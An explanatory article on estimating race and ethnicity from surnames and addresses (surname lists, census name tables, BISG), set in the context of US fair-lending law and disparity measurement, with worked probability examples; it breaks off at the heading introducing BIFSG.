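# Inferring race and ethnicity from names: BISG, ethnicolr and their use in measuring disparities

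## Why records lack race, and what inferring it means

Inferring race from names means estimating a person's race or ethnicity from their name, and usually their address, when there is no record of how they identify themselves. In the United States, regulators, lenders, health researchers and social scientists do it mainly to find out whether an institution treats racial groups differently. One widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez report in *Imputing Race* (2026), a comparison of seven such methods, that citations to the three papers behind BISG more than tripled between 2020 and 2024.

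Suppose a US finance company lends to people who buy cars through dealerships, and a regulator asks whether its Black borrowers pay higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar credit. The company has each borrower's name, address, income, credit score and rate, but not their race, which federal law generally forbids it to ask about. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices consumer lending, describes this problem in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The agency needs to know borrowers' race to test car loans for discrimination, so it uses a proxy, which is an estimate of each person's race used in place of the missing information.

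### The ban on asking

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, bars lenders from asking applicants their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). Congress first passed the act to remedy credit discrimination against women and later extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group.

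The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B, argued that lenders are less likely to misuse data they never collect. Critics answered that the ban on collecting it also keeps researchers and regulators from finding discrimination. The Board reconsidered the ban in 2003 and kept it. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, set out both positions in *Fair Lending* (2008). The legal scholar Winnie Taylor called the result "the missing data problem" in the subtitle of *Proving Racial Discrimination and Monitoring Fair Lending Compliance* (2011). The Board's argument is weakest in a car showroom, where a dealer who meets the customer forms a view of the customer's race without asking, even though the ban prevents any record of it.

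A lender may ask applicants their race to test its own compliance, provided it tells them that they need not answer and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on the answer. A court or an enforcement agency can also order a lender to collect this information, and Regulation B generally requires the small-business lenders it covers to ask about a firm's principal owners. The CFPB rewrote other parts of the regulation in April 2026 but did not change the provisions on what a creditor may ask.

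Home loans are the main exception. When someone applies to buy or refinance their main home, the lender must ask for their race and ethnicity under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires the lenders it covers to report the answers. The applicant may decline. If they decline in person or over video, the loan officer must still record a race "on the basis of visual observation or surname". The HMDA instructions, *Appendix B to Part 1003*, require the lender to flag such an entry, and only applicants can choose the finer categories, such as Korean or Mexican. If the applicant declines online, by post or by telephone, the field stays blank. Mortgage records therefore contain some races that a loan officer inferred from a name, without a formula or a stated margin of error.

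Outside credit, records lack race for more ordinary reasons. Health plans may ask members for their race, but members need not answer, and enrolment files from employers often arrive with the field empty. Online platforms collect a name, an email address and perhaps a payment card when someone opens an account, and have no routine reason to ask about race. Researchers can sometimes get it from another file, and have matched bank accounts to voter rolls and tax records to a census survey. But cost, privacy law and data-use restrictions often rule this out, as Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez note, leaving estimation as the only option.

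### Measuring a disparity and deciding about a person

The regulator may be looking for either of two kinds of discrimination by the car lender. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when the lender charges a woman more because she is Black. Disparate impact requires no intent. Suppose the lender lets dealers add up to two percentage points to the interest rate at their discretion, and Black borrowers end up with the larger additions. Under a disparate-impact theory, that neutral policy can be unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet with less disparity. Regulation B recognised the theory from 1977 until a CFPB rule removed it in July 2026, though a lawsuit seeks to overturn the change. A disparate-impact claim requires a comparison between groups, and such comparisons also serve as evidence of intent. Making them requires knowing which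 group each borrower belongs to.

Estimating race after a lender has set its prices does not change anyone's loan, but using the same estimates in the lender's pricing model could. Regulation B, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), forbids a creditor to consider race "in any aspect of a credit transaction" except where the law permits or requires it. According to NCLC, the narrower 2026 text still covers neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people by race.

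In an audit, a wrong guess about one borrower's race slightly distorts an average, whereas in a lending decision it affects that borrower directly. Some uses fall between the two. For example, a lender might use estimated race to test several pricing formulas and adopt the one with the smallest gap between groups. The estimates then help determine which formula is used, even though the formula doesn't take an applicant's estimated race into account.

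### Which race the estimate is meant to match

A borrower may write "Black" on a form, seem Hispanic to the car dealer, and have a surname whose bearers are mostly white. Her self-reported, perceived and inferred race then all differ, without any clerical error. Most work in this field also treats ethnicity as part of race, with "Hispanic" as a single category alongside "White", "Black" and "Asian".

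From 1790 until 1950, US census enumerators recorded people's race as they perceived it. People first reported their own race in 1960, when the census moved to mail. Many administrative records still rely on an observer's perception, so the race recorded depends on the observer. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite a study by Dobre and Witzen (2023) in which mortgage lenders were more likely to contradict an applicant's stated race when the two were from different racial groups. They also cite evidence from Luh (2022) that some highway patrol officers may have misreported drivers' race on purpose to hide their own bias.

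Self-report avoids the trouble with observers because only one person's answer counts. Federal guidelines prefer it, and nearly every test of a proxy uses it as the benchmark. But it is still a convention, and it is awkward for some purposes. A car dealer who discriminates acts on the race he perceives, which he may infer from a face, an accent or the same surname that the proxy uses. An auditor with every borrower's self-report would still be measuring something slightly different from what the dealer responded to.

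Self-reported race also changes with the categories and questions used. The census has changed its racial definitions dozens of times. It added "Chinese" in 1870, applied a "one drop rule" in 1930, introduced a question on Hispanic ethnicity in 1970 and let people choose more than one race in 2000. The number of people reporting two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. A substantial share of that rise came from changes in the question's design and in how the Census Bureau coded the answers, as Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. A proxy that assigns each person to one group has no good way to match the answers of people who report more than one.

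When forms ask about ethnicity and race separately, a large and growing share of Hispanic respondents give no race or choose "Some Other Race". Fewer do so when a single question covers both, according to research summarised on the federal page *Question Format*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) adopted a combined question for all federal data, allowing multiple answers and adding a Middle Eastern or North African category separate from White. The Census Bureau (2024) expected to use the combined question in the 2030 census.

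That plan is now in serious doubt. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) revealed that in May 2026 the bureau went back to the 1997 standards for its large annual household survey, the American Community Survey. In September the bureau went further. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposes a count that "should be colorblind" and would bar race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 form. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that the proposal had drawn nearly 150,000 comments, most of them hostile, when the comment period closed on 2 November. The bureau must send Congress its list of topics by 1 April 2027.

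The outcome matters for proxies because BISG uses tables of surnames and neighbourhoods built from census answers. The bureau could still ask about race in smaller surveys or take it from government records, but Contreras reports that the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking. If records replaced answers, some of the figures behind the proxies might themselves be based on other people's guesses about a person's race.

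### Probabilities, labels and how to judge them

Every estimate of this kind uses conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. If 1,000 people share a surname and 600 of them are Black, the probability that a person is Black given that surname is 60%.

Often the available figure runs in the other direction: how common a surname is among Black people, when the auditor wants to know how likely its bearers are to be Black. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

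P(Black | surname) = P(Black) × P(surname | Black) ÷ P(surname)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, a town might have 10,000 residents, of whom 2,000 are Black. Suppose that three in every 1,000 Black residents have a certain surname, compared with one in every 1,000 other residents. Then 6 Black residents and 8 others have the surname, so the probability that someone with the surname is Black is 6 out of 14, or about 43%. The formula gives the same result: 0.2 × 0.003 ÷ 0.0014 ≈ 0.43. Although the surname is three times as common among Black residents, most people who have it are not Black because Black residents are a minority in the town.

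The 43% is a race probability, the estimated chance that a person belongs to a group given the available information about them. The CFPB's published code, *proxy methodology*, computes such probabilities from surname and address. Many users want a category instead, so they convert the probability into a hard label, either the most likely group or any group whose probability passes a set threshold such as 80%. The most likely label for all 14 bearers of the surname is "not Black", which is wrong for six of them, so any count of the town's Black residents based on these labels omits those six.

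Precision and recall measure how good the labels are. If an auditor labels 100 borrowers Black and 80 of them are, precision is 80%. If the file contains 160 Black borrowers in all, the auditor has found half of them, and recall is 50%. Requiring a higher probability before assigning a label usually raises precision and lowers recall.

Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. The town's 43% estimate is well calibrated, since 6 of the surname's 14 bearers are Black, even though the labels drawn from it have a recall of zero for that surname. But calibration can be nearly worthless by itself. Giving every resident the town's overall figure of 20% would be well calibrated but would not distinguish between any two people.

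It also holds only for one population. If all 6 Black bearers of the surname take out car loans but only 4 of the other 8 do, the true share among the lender's customers is 60%, so an estimate that was exactly right for the town is much too low for the lender. Car borrowers, patients and job applicants are never a random sample of the census population, so any use of a proxy built on census tables can produce this kind of error.

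### Where names and self-reports appear together

Checking a proxy requires a dataset with names, locations and self-reported race, and few exist. The CFPB tested its proxy on a sample of mortgage applicants, whom lenders must ask about race. Researchers without access to confidential loan files rely mostly on two public sources. One is voter records from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina, which began collecting self-reported race after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The other is loan data from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent to small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic and recorded race for some borrowers. The government released the data after a freedom-of-information request.

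The voter files have a serious drawback as a test because several methods were built using them. Current versions of BISG take some of their surname figures from the six states' files, and a machine-learning tool called Zest Race Predictor was trained on three of them. A method may therefore score well on the North Carolina rolls only because it was built using many of the same names. For that reason, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez used loans from the Paycheck Protection Program. They kept the 267,212 loans that had a self-reported race, an identifiable personal name and a valid zip code.

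Those loans are an imperfect benchmark. The addresses belong to businesses, so the owners may live in different neighbourhoods. The sample also leaves out every borrower who skipped the race question. García and Darity (2022), cited by Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, found that people's willingness to report their race is correlated with their economic outcomes. The missing borrowers may therefore differ from those in the benchmark, and lenders and regulators need estimates for people who, like them, have no answer on file.

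## Lists of surnames that mark a group

In the oldest method of estimating race when records lack it, researchers compile a list of surnames typical of a group. They then count everyone with a listed surname as a member and everyone else as a non-member, without assigning probabilities.

The Census Bureau used this method in 1950 to count people "of Spanish surname" in the Southwest. Clerks sorted the names using written instructions and reference lists, so the count depended on their skill. Robert Buechley, who had studied lung cancer among Mexican American women in California, wanted a rule that any clerk could apply with the same result. In 1961 he published a fixed list of 306 surnames, which covered 70% of the Spanish-named mothers of Spanish-named children born in California in one year.

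A few years later Buechley, in *Characteristic Name Sets of Spanish Populations*, used the list to measure what would now be called a disparity. Of 45,168 physicians and surgeons in a California directory, 212 had a listed surname. The list covered about 70% of the group, so he scaled the count up to 303, or 0.67% of the profession. That was less than a tenth of the group's share of the state's population. The adjustment assumes that Spanish-surnamed doctors have the same mix of surnames as Spanish-surnamed mothers, but the two mixes differed somewhat. The directory included 11 doctors with names typical of New Mexico, when 25 were expected, and 25 with Central American names, when 15 were expected.

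### Checking names against census answers

The Census Bureau had no large file linking names to ethnicity when it compiled its 1980 list, so its demographers took the 1.4 million distinct surnames on 1977 federal tax returns and looked for those whose bearers lived where Hispanic people lived. They identified 12,497 surnames as "Spanish" this way.

*Building a Spanish Surname List for the 1990's* (Word and Perkins, 1996) tabulated how people with each surname had answered the 1990 census question on Hispanic origin. This was possible because the Census Bureau had attached names to about 7 million census records after the count to estimate how many people it had missed. Word and Perkins used 1.9 million householders and left out women who had ever married, since many had a husband's surname.

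Among these householders, common surnames usually belonged either mostly to Hispanic people or mostly to non-Hispanic people. For example, 94.5% of Garcias said they were Hispanic, compared with 0.7% of Smiths. A few names fell in between, such as Silva (57%) and Santos (60%). Adding Silva to a list raises recall but lowers precision, and Word and Perkins let users decide whether to include such names. A publisher seeking readers for a Spanish-language magazine would probably include Silva, while a researcher studying death rates might not.

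Rare surnames had too few bearers for a reliable percentage, so Word and Perkins also looked at spelling. None of the more common Hispanic surnames contained a K or a W, and hardly any had a double letter other than RR or LL.

Even a perfect list could not match the census exactly. When interviewers went back to people who had reported Hispanic origin in the 1990 census, about 7% said they were not Hispanic.

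### Lists for Asian groups and health records

The 1990 census sample was too small for compiling lists of Asian surnames, since it included fewer than 10,000 people from any one Asian group. *Asian American ethnic identification by surname* (Lauderdale and Kestenbaum, 2000) instead used Social Security records of 1.8 million people born in Asia before 1941, with country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. A surname went on a group's list if at least half the people with that name were born in the group's country.

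One set of lists is for records that already identify a person as Asian, and another is for records with no race at all. The second set is harder to build. Among Asian-born people named Bang, 76% came from Korea, but Social Security had coded only 22% of all Bangs as neither Black nor white. Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate that 17% of all Bangs are Korean, too few to include the name in the second set.

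In Canada, Shah, Chiu and colleagues (2010) relied on judgement to compile the lists in *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data*. Researchers of South Asian origin reviewed 13,949 candidate names and removed any that were also common elsewhere, leaving 9,950. The final list does not include Khan, Ali or Shah. The team made a Chinese list of 1,133 names in a similar way and tested both lists against the ethnicity that 69,859 Ontario residents had reported in a health survey.

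British researchers wrote software for the same job. Nam Pehchan and SANGRA look for South Asian first names and surnames, while Onomap covers many groups. *Ethnicity estimation using family naming practices* describes how Onomap's developers used a computer to group first names and surnames that tend to occur together in population registers, and how researchers then labelled each cluster by culture or language. *British surname origins, population structure and health outcomes* reports that Onomap's British surnames identified white British people well when checked against the Scottish birth register and the 2011 census.

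| List or program | Tested on | Recall | Precision | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish surnames (1980 list) | 1990 US census sample | 80% | 90% | Lauderdale and Kestenbaum |
| Japanese | 1990 US census sample | 71% | 92% | Lauderdale and Kestenbaum |
| Chinese (US list) | 1990 US census sample | 70% | 76% | Lauderdale and Kestenbaum |
| Asian Indian | 1990 US census sample | 38% | 77% | Lauderdale and Kestenbaum |
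| Filipino | 1990 US census sample | 29% | 86% | Lauderdale and Kestenbaum |
| Chinese (Ontario list) | Ontario health survey | 80% | 92% | Shah and colleagues |
| South Asian (Ontario list) | Ontario health survey | 50% | 89% | Shah and colleagues |
| Nam Pehchan (South Asian) | UK national sample | 61% | 97% | Shah and colleagues |
| SANGRA (South Asian) | Several English data sources | 89–96% | 80–89% | Shah and colleagues |

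Most of these lists have higher precision than recall because their makers dropped names that several groups share. A researcher can use them to assemble a group of patients who are fairly sure to be South Asian, but they are less suited to estimating what share of all heart patients are South Asian, since the Ontario list misses half of the South Asian patients. The patients a list finds may also be unrepresentative of their group. Lauderdale and Kestenbaum suspected that their Indian list would miss Muslims more often than Hindus, because names derived from Arabic are less distinctively Indian.

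### Why precision changes from place to place

A list's precision depends heavily on how common the group is in the population being studied. Suppose an analyst applies the Ontario Chinese list in two cities of 100,000 people, one 4% Chinese, like the Ontario sample, and the other 0.4% Chinese. In both cities, 80.2% of Chinese residents and 0.3% of everyone else have a listed surname, the rates that Shah and colleagues measured.

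| | City with 4% Chinese | City with 0.4% Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese residents | 4,000 | 400 |
| Chinese residents with a listed surname | 3,208 | 321 |
| Other residents with a listed surname | 288 | 299 |
| Precision | 92% | 52% |

Recall is the same in both cities, and the number of false matches is nearly the same because nearly everyone in both cities is non-Chinese. But the second city has only a tenth as many true matches, so almost half the people the analyst labels Chinese are not Chinese.

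In the Ontario results, for example, the South Asian list had a precision of 95% among people who had immigrated within the past ten years and 59% among people born in Canada. Shah and colleagues suggested intermarriage and changing identity as reasons. Their figures also imply that South Asians made up about 27% of the recent immigrants but only about 0.6% of the Canadian-born, a difference that could by itself account for most of the drop in precision.

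Nam Pehchan shows the same pattern. Its precision was 97% in the national sample but only 63% in another test, cited in *Outcomes following percutaneous coronary intervention and coronary artery bypass grafting surgery*, a Canadian study of heart patients. In that test the program found 90.5% of South Asian people and wrongly flagged 0.6% of others. Together with the 63% precision, these rates imply that about 1% of the people tested were South Asian. South Asians also made up about 1% of the people screened in a UK study, *Comparative levels and time trends in blood pressure, total cholesterol*. Researchers in that study inspected the names Nam Pehchan had flagged and judged 27% of them definitely not South Asian.

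The same arithmetic applies to a single surname. Grofman and Garcia (2014), in *Using Spanish Surname Ratios to Estimate Proportion Hispanic via Bayes Theorem*, calculated from census data that 2.61% of Hispanic people and 0.041% of other people are named Garcia. By Bayes' rule, about 39% of Garcias are Hispanic in a town where Hispanic people are 1% of residents, 88% where they are 10%, and 98% where they are half. The calculation assumes that Hispanic people everywhere have the same mix of surnames, but Buechley had already found that the mix varies by place. Garza ranked sixth among Spanish surnames in San Antonio births but 126th in California.

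### Where names mislead

Marriage moves surnames between groups. When Word and Perkins included women who had married, the Hispanic share fell from 94.5% to 91.0% among Garcias and rose from 0.7% to 1.2% among Smiths. The problem is greater in groups whose members more often marry outside the group. In 1990, according to Lauderdale and Kestenbaum, only 55% of married Japanese American women and 63% of married Filipino American women had husbands of the same ethnicity, compared with at least 80% in most of the other groups they studied. The effect was small for Chinese women in Canada, who seldom married out. One list of Chinese surnames identified 73.2% of those who were married and 76.7% of those who had never married.

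Adoption has a similar effect. A child born in Korea and adopted by white Americans will usually have their surname, so a list of Korean surnames will miss that child.

Filipinos are hard to identify by surname because Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, and Spanish surnames are still common there. Lauderdale and Kestenbaum made a list of Filipino surnames for use with people already known to be Asian. Its four most frequent names are Reyes, Santos, Garcia and Cruz, and it found 71% of Filipinos in the census sample. For records without race, they had to remove every name on the Spanish list, and recall fell to 29%. The overlap does much less harm to Spanish lists, since Hispanic Americans greatly outnumber Filipino Americans.

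Surname lists work worst for Black Americans. Many enslaved people and their descendants took English surnames that were already common among white Southerners, in some cases a slaveholder's. *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000* (Word, Coleman and colleagues) ranks the 1,000 most common surnames by how concentrated they were in each group. The top ten Hispanic names were all more than 94% Hispanic, and the top ten Asian names were all more than 95% Asian. The top two Black names were Washington, at 89.9% Black, and Jefferson, at 75.2%, while Jackson, in fifth place, was only 53% Black. A list containing only Washington would be precise, but it would find well under 1% of Black Americans. Adding Jackson would bring in hundreds of thousands of people, nearly half of whom are not Black.

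Immigration has since added some distinctive names. Pierre and Mohamed joined Washington, Jefferson and Booker among the surnames most associated with Black Americans in 2020, according to AP's *Asian surnames have been the fastest-growing in the US*. But Pierre and Mohamed identify families of recent immigrant origin, so a sample drawn with those names would poorly represent Black Americans as a whole.

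The surname Lee presents several of these difficulties. Chinese, Korean, white and Black families all use it. Lauderdale and Kestenbaum could not assign it to any one country even among people born in Asia, and the Ontario team left it off the Chinese list. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *lBISG* that a language model asked for Asian surnames included Lee, although most Florida voters with that name are white or Black.

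### From lists to frequency tables

Word and Perkins took the first step beyond lists when they released figures for 25,277 surnames, including Smith and Jones, so that users could set their own cutoff. Grofman and Garcia found that users chose very different cutoffs, with some studies counting fewer than 700 surnames as Hispanic and others more than 12,000.

With a table, an analyst doesn't have to choose a cutoff and can give each Silva a 57% chance of being Hispanic instead of counting all of them or none. A table can also include names that would work poorly on a list, such as Jackson. Many Jacksons are not Black, but knowing that a borrower has that name raises the chance that she is Black from about 12% to 53%.

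The 2000 census supplied the first table drawn from a full count. Word and colleagues started with the names of almost 270 million people and found more than 6 million distinct surnames. About 65% of these belonged to a single person, often because a scanner had misread the handwriting or someone had written a full name in one box. The published table covers the 151,671 surnames shared by at least 100 people and gives the racial breakdown of the people with each name. The 2010 edition has 162,253 surnames, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census*.

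The U.S. Census Bureau released its 2020 name tables on 14 April 2026. *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names, each held by at least 100 people. The bureau alters the counts slightly to protect privacy, which makes some of them negative. It removes the negative counts from the standard files but keeps them in a separate set for researchers.

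The U.S. Census Bureau had not published first names since the 1990 census, and those came from a sample. Racial breakdowns of common first names were not public before April, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026). First names should help most where marriage has changed a surname, because a woman who takes her husband's last name normally keeps her first. However, the bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) explains that the files contain no combinations of first and last names, so an analyst can look up Michelle and Lee separately but must make an assumption about how the two combine.

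Surname tables still have the problem of the two cities. The 2020 table lists 91% of people named Garcia as Hispanic, but that is a national average. Adjusting it to a particular town requires knowing where a person lives, and BISG adds that information.

### The people missing from the table

By Dasanaike and Imai's count, the 2020 surname table covers 90.2% of the US population, which leaves out about 32.6 million people. The first-name table covers 91.1%. Nationally, the racial and ethnic makeup of people with listed surnames is close to the country's. Of those people, 18.0% are Hispanic, against 18.7% of the population, and 6.2% are Asian, against 5.9%.

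The gap is less even in the voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where Dasanaike and Imai compared two million names with the table. They report that 16–18% of Asian voters, 10–12% of Hispanic voters and 6–11% of white voters have unlisted surnames. The Hispanic figure looks too low. In their own breakdown of the combined files, Hispanic voters are 31% of those with unlisted surnames and 10% of the rest, which implies that about 30% of Hispanic voters have unlisted surnames. On either figure, Hispanic and Asian voters are more likely than white voters to have surnames missing from the table.

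Dasanaike and Imai attribute this to the 100-person minimum, which excludes surnames that are common in immigrant communities but rare nationally. Double surnames may also contribute. The bureau deleted spaces and hyphens when it prepared the 2000 table, so Lopez-Garcia became "Lopezgarcia". Lopez and Garcia are two of the most common surnames in the United States, but a combination of them can easily have fewer than 100 bearers.

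For someone with an unlisted surname, standard BISG software uses the national racial makeup instead of a surname figure. The estimate then depends entirely on the person's address, unless the analyst uses a newer method that infers race from the spelling of rare names.

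## BISG: combining a surname with an address

A surname table gives every Lee in the United States the same 44% chance of being Asian, whether the person lives in Honolulu or rural Alabama. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) adjusts that figure using the racial makeup of the area where the person lives. The address is most useful for Black Americans, the group hardest to identify by surname alone.

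### What names and addresses each contribute

Surnames distinguish Hispanic and Asian Americans from other groups because most of their families came from countries whose surnames were once rare in the United States. Hispanic people are also more concentrated in a few surnames than white people are. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026), the ten most common surnames in each group cover 14.2% of Hispanic people and 4.4% of white people.

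Addresses help identify Black Americans because many live in neighbourhoods where most residents are Black. Someone who lives in a neighbourhood that is 80% Black is probably Black, whatever her surname. Black Americans are more residentially segregated from white Americans than Hispanic or Asian Americans are. Asian Americans are only about 6% of the population and more often live where another group is the majority, so an address alone would usually suggest the wrong group for them.

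Fiscella and Fremont (2006), in *Use of Geocoding and Surname Analysis to Estimate Race and Ethnicity*, reviewed both methods for health plans that wanted to compare the care their members received. Geocoding converts an address into a map location, which an analyst can then match to census figures for the area. Fiscella and Fremont found geocoding unreliable for Hispanic and Asian people, and surname analysis inaccurate for Black people. The accuracy of geocoding also depended on how segregated the region was.

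One way to combine surnames and addresses is to use them in sequence. Surname lists first identify people who are probably Hispanic or Asian, and addresses are then used to classify everyone else as Black or white. Elliott, Fremont and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Racial/Ethnic Disparities via Indirect Estimation*, call this "sequential triage". The method is simple, but once a surname list has labelled someone Hispanic, her address can't change the label.

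Elliott, Fremont and colleagues (2008), in *A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities*, instead used Bayes' rule, so that surname and address both count for everyone. They compared the methods on nearly two million members of a national health plan. The Bayesian method was better than addresses alone at estimating both individuals' race and each group's share of the membership. A non-Bayesian combination of surname and address was better than addresses alone for individuals but worse for group shares.

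That first Bayesian version still relied on surname lists, which only separate listed names from unlisted ones. *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) replaced the lists with the Census Bureau's table of surnames by race from the 2000 census. The "Improved" in BISG's name refers to this change. BISG produces six probabilities for each person, one each for Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial.

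### The formula and its tables

Write r for a race, s for a surname and g for a place. BISG calculates

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The symbol Σ means the sum of the product in brackets across all six groups. Dividing by this sum makes the six probabilities total 100%.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| P(r \| s) | The share of people with the surname who belong to group r | The Census Bureau's surname table |
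| P(g \| r) | The share of group r's national population that lives in the place | Census counts of residents by race, for the place and the country |

An exact calculation would use P(g | r, s), the chance that a person of a given race *and surname* lives in a given place. For an Asian person named Lee, this is the share of all Asian Lees in the country who live in a particular neighbourhood. The census publishes no such table, so BISG relies on substituting the share of all Asian Americans who live in that neighbourhood.

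An analyst can also start with the neighbourhood and adjust for the surname. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, write the formula this way, with P(r | g) × P(s | r) in place of the product above. By Bayes' rule, both versions are proportional to

P(r | g) × P(r | s) ÷ P(r)

where P(r) is the group's share of the national population. This form is the easiest to work through by hand. The analyst takes the neighbourhood's racial makeup and multiplies each group's share by a ratio that shows how over-represented the group is among people with the surname.

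The surname and place tables can come from different censuses. The CFPB moved to 2020 census counts for places in April 2024, but the surname table it had adopted in 2017 came from the 2010 census. To cover more borrowers, the agency added 5,155 surnames that appeared only in the 2000 table. Its place counts include only residents aged 18 and over, which suits files of borrowers.

### The surname Lee in three neighbourhoods

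The surname Lee is a good test because several groups share it. The web page *How Common Is the Last Name Lee?* reproduces the name's racial breakdown in the 2020 census. The table below compares it with the breakdown of the whole population in that census. "Others" combines American Indian and multiracial people, whom BISG treats as two separate groups.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander | Others |
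|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People named Lee | 33.24% | 15.26% | 2.53% | 43.90% | 5.06% |
| US population | 57.8% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Ratio | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 7.20 | 1.05 |

The population row adds up to 99.5% because the surname table has no place for people who chose only "Some Other Race".

The population of an invented neighbourhood is 85% white, 4% Black, 5% Hispanic, 3% Asian and 3% other. Multiplying each share by its ratio gives 49.3 for white, 5.0 for Black, 0.7 for Hispanic, 21.6 for Asian and 3.2 for other, a total of 79.8. A resident named Lee therefore has a 62% chance of being white (49.3 ÷ 79.8) and a 27% chance of being Asian (21.6 ÷ 79.8). The next table shows the same calculation for two more invented neighbourhoods.

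| Neighbourhood | | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | All residents | 85% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| | Residents named Lee | 62% | 6% | 1% | 27% | 4% |
| Mostly Black | All residents | 9% | 80% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| | Residents named Lee | 4% | 85% | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| Mostly Asian | All residents | 20% | 3% | 12% | 60% | 5% |
| | Residents named Lee | 3% | 1% | under 1% | 95% | 1% |

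In the mostly Black neighbourhood, the estimate depends almost entirely on the address. Lee is only slightly more common among Black Americans than in the population as a whole, so the name raises the chance of being Black from 80% to 85%. In the mostly white neighbourhood the surname matters far more, making the chance of being Asian nine times what it would be based on the address alone. An analyst who had to assign each person a single race would still label people named Lee there as white, and would be wrong 38% of the time even if every figure in the calculation were right.

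### When surname and place are not independent

BISG assumes that surname and place are independent within each race. Under this assumption, once we know that someone is Asian, knowing her surname doesn't help us predict where she lives.

This is not true of families, because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. Suppose a rare surname belongs to 100 members of a white family in Ohio and 100 members of a Black family in one Georgia county. In the surname table, 50% of people with that name are Black. If the Georgia county is 70% white and 30% Black, BISG gives a resident with the name about a 67% chance of being Black, although everyone in the county who has the name is Black.

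It is also untrue of groups that combine people from many countries. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, note that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. Decter-Frain (2022), in *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?*, notes that California's Hispanic population is mostly of Mexican origin, while Florida's largest Hispanic inflow comes from Cuba.

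In the Lee example, suppose the mostly Asian neighbourhood is Vietnamese, and its Asian residents are only a tenth as likely to be named Lee as Asian Americans in general. The ratio for Asian residents should then be 0.72 instead of 7.20, and the chance that a Lee who lives there is Asian falls from 95% to 66%. BISG would still give 95%, because its tables put Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans in one group.

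Greengard and Gelman measured the error from BISG's independence assumption by building its tables from Florida's 2020 voter file, which records self-reported race, and then applying the method to the same voters. Because the tables were exactly right for these voters, any error had to come from the assumption. Statewide, the estimated number of voters in each group was within about 2% of the truth. But BISG undercounted Asian voters in 90% of counties and Hispanic voters in 88%. In nearly half of all counties, it undercounted Hispanic voters by at least a quarter.

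Those results are consistent only if overcounts in a few counties with many Hispanic and Asian voters offset undercounts in most of the others. An analyst who checked only the state total would conclude that the method worked. The size of the errors varied with county population, but Greengard and Gelman did not investigate why. Rural counties often have small populations and few minority residents, so the causes are hard to separate.

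### Block, tract or ZIP code

The "place" in the formula can be any area for which the census publishes counts by race. A census block is often a single city block. A block group combines neighbouring blocks and usually has 600 to 3,000 residents, and a tract has about 4,000. ZIP codes are postal areas and can be much larger.

Smaller areas usually give better estimates because a ZIP code can contain both a Black neighbourhood and a white one, and its average describes neither. According to research that Decter-Frain cites, blocks give the best results, but matching people to ZIP codes achieves most of the possible gain.

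Larger areas can be much less informative. Greengard and Gelman used counties, and measured each method's error as the gap between its predicted race shares and the true ones, from 0 (perfect) to 2. In Florida the error was 0.69 with the county alone, 0.25 with the surname alone and 0.18 with both. In western North Carolina the county alone did better than the surname alone, 0.20 against 0.34, and using both reduced the error to 0.12.

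Small areas also have drawbacks. People move after the census, and one new family can noticeably change the makeup of a block of 40 residents. The Census Bureau also adds random noise to its 2020 counts to protect privacy, and this noise matters most where the counts are small. Addresses may be incomplete, and a post office box doesn't show which block its owner lives on. The CFPB's code therefore uses the block group if the address is precise enough, otherwise the tract, and the ZIP code as a last resort.

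Using a smaller area does not make surname and place independent. Moving from county to block data separates a Korean district from a Chinese one, but BISG still uses the same national figures for Asian surnames in both.

### BIFSG: adding the first name

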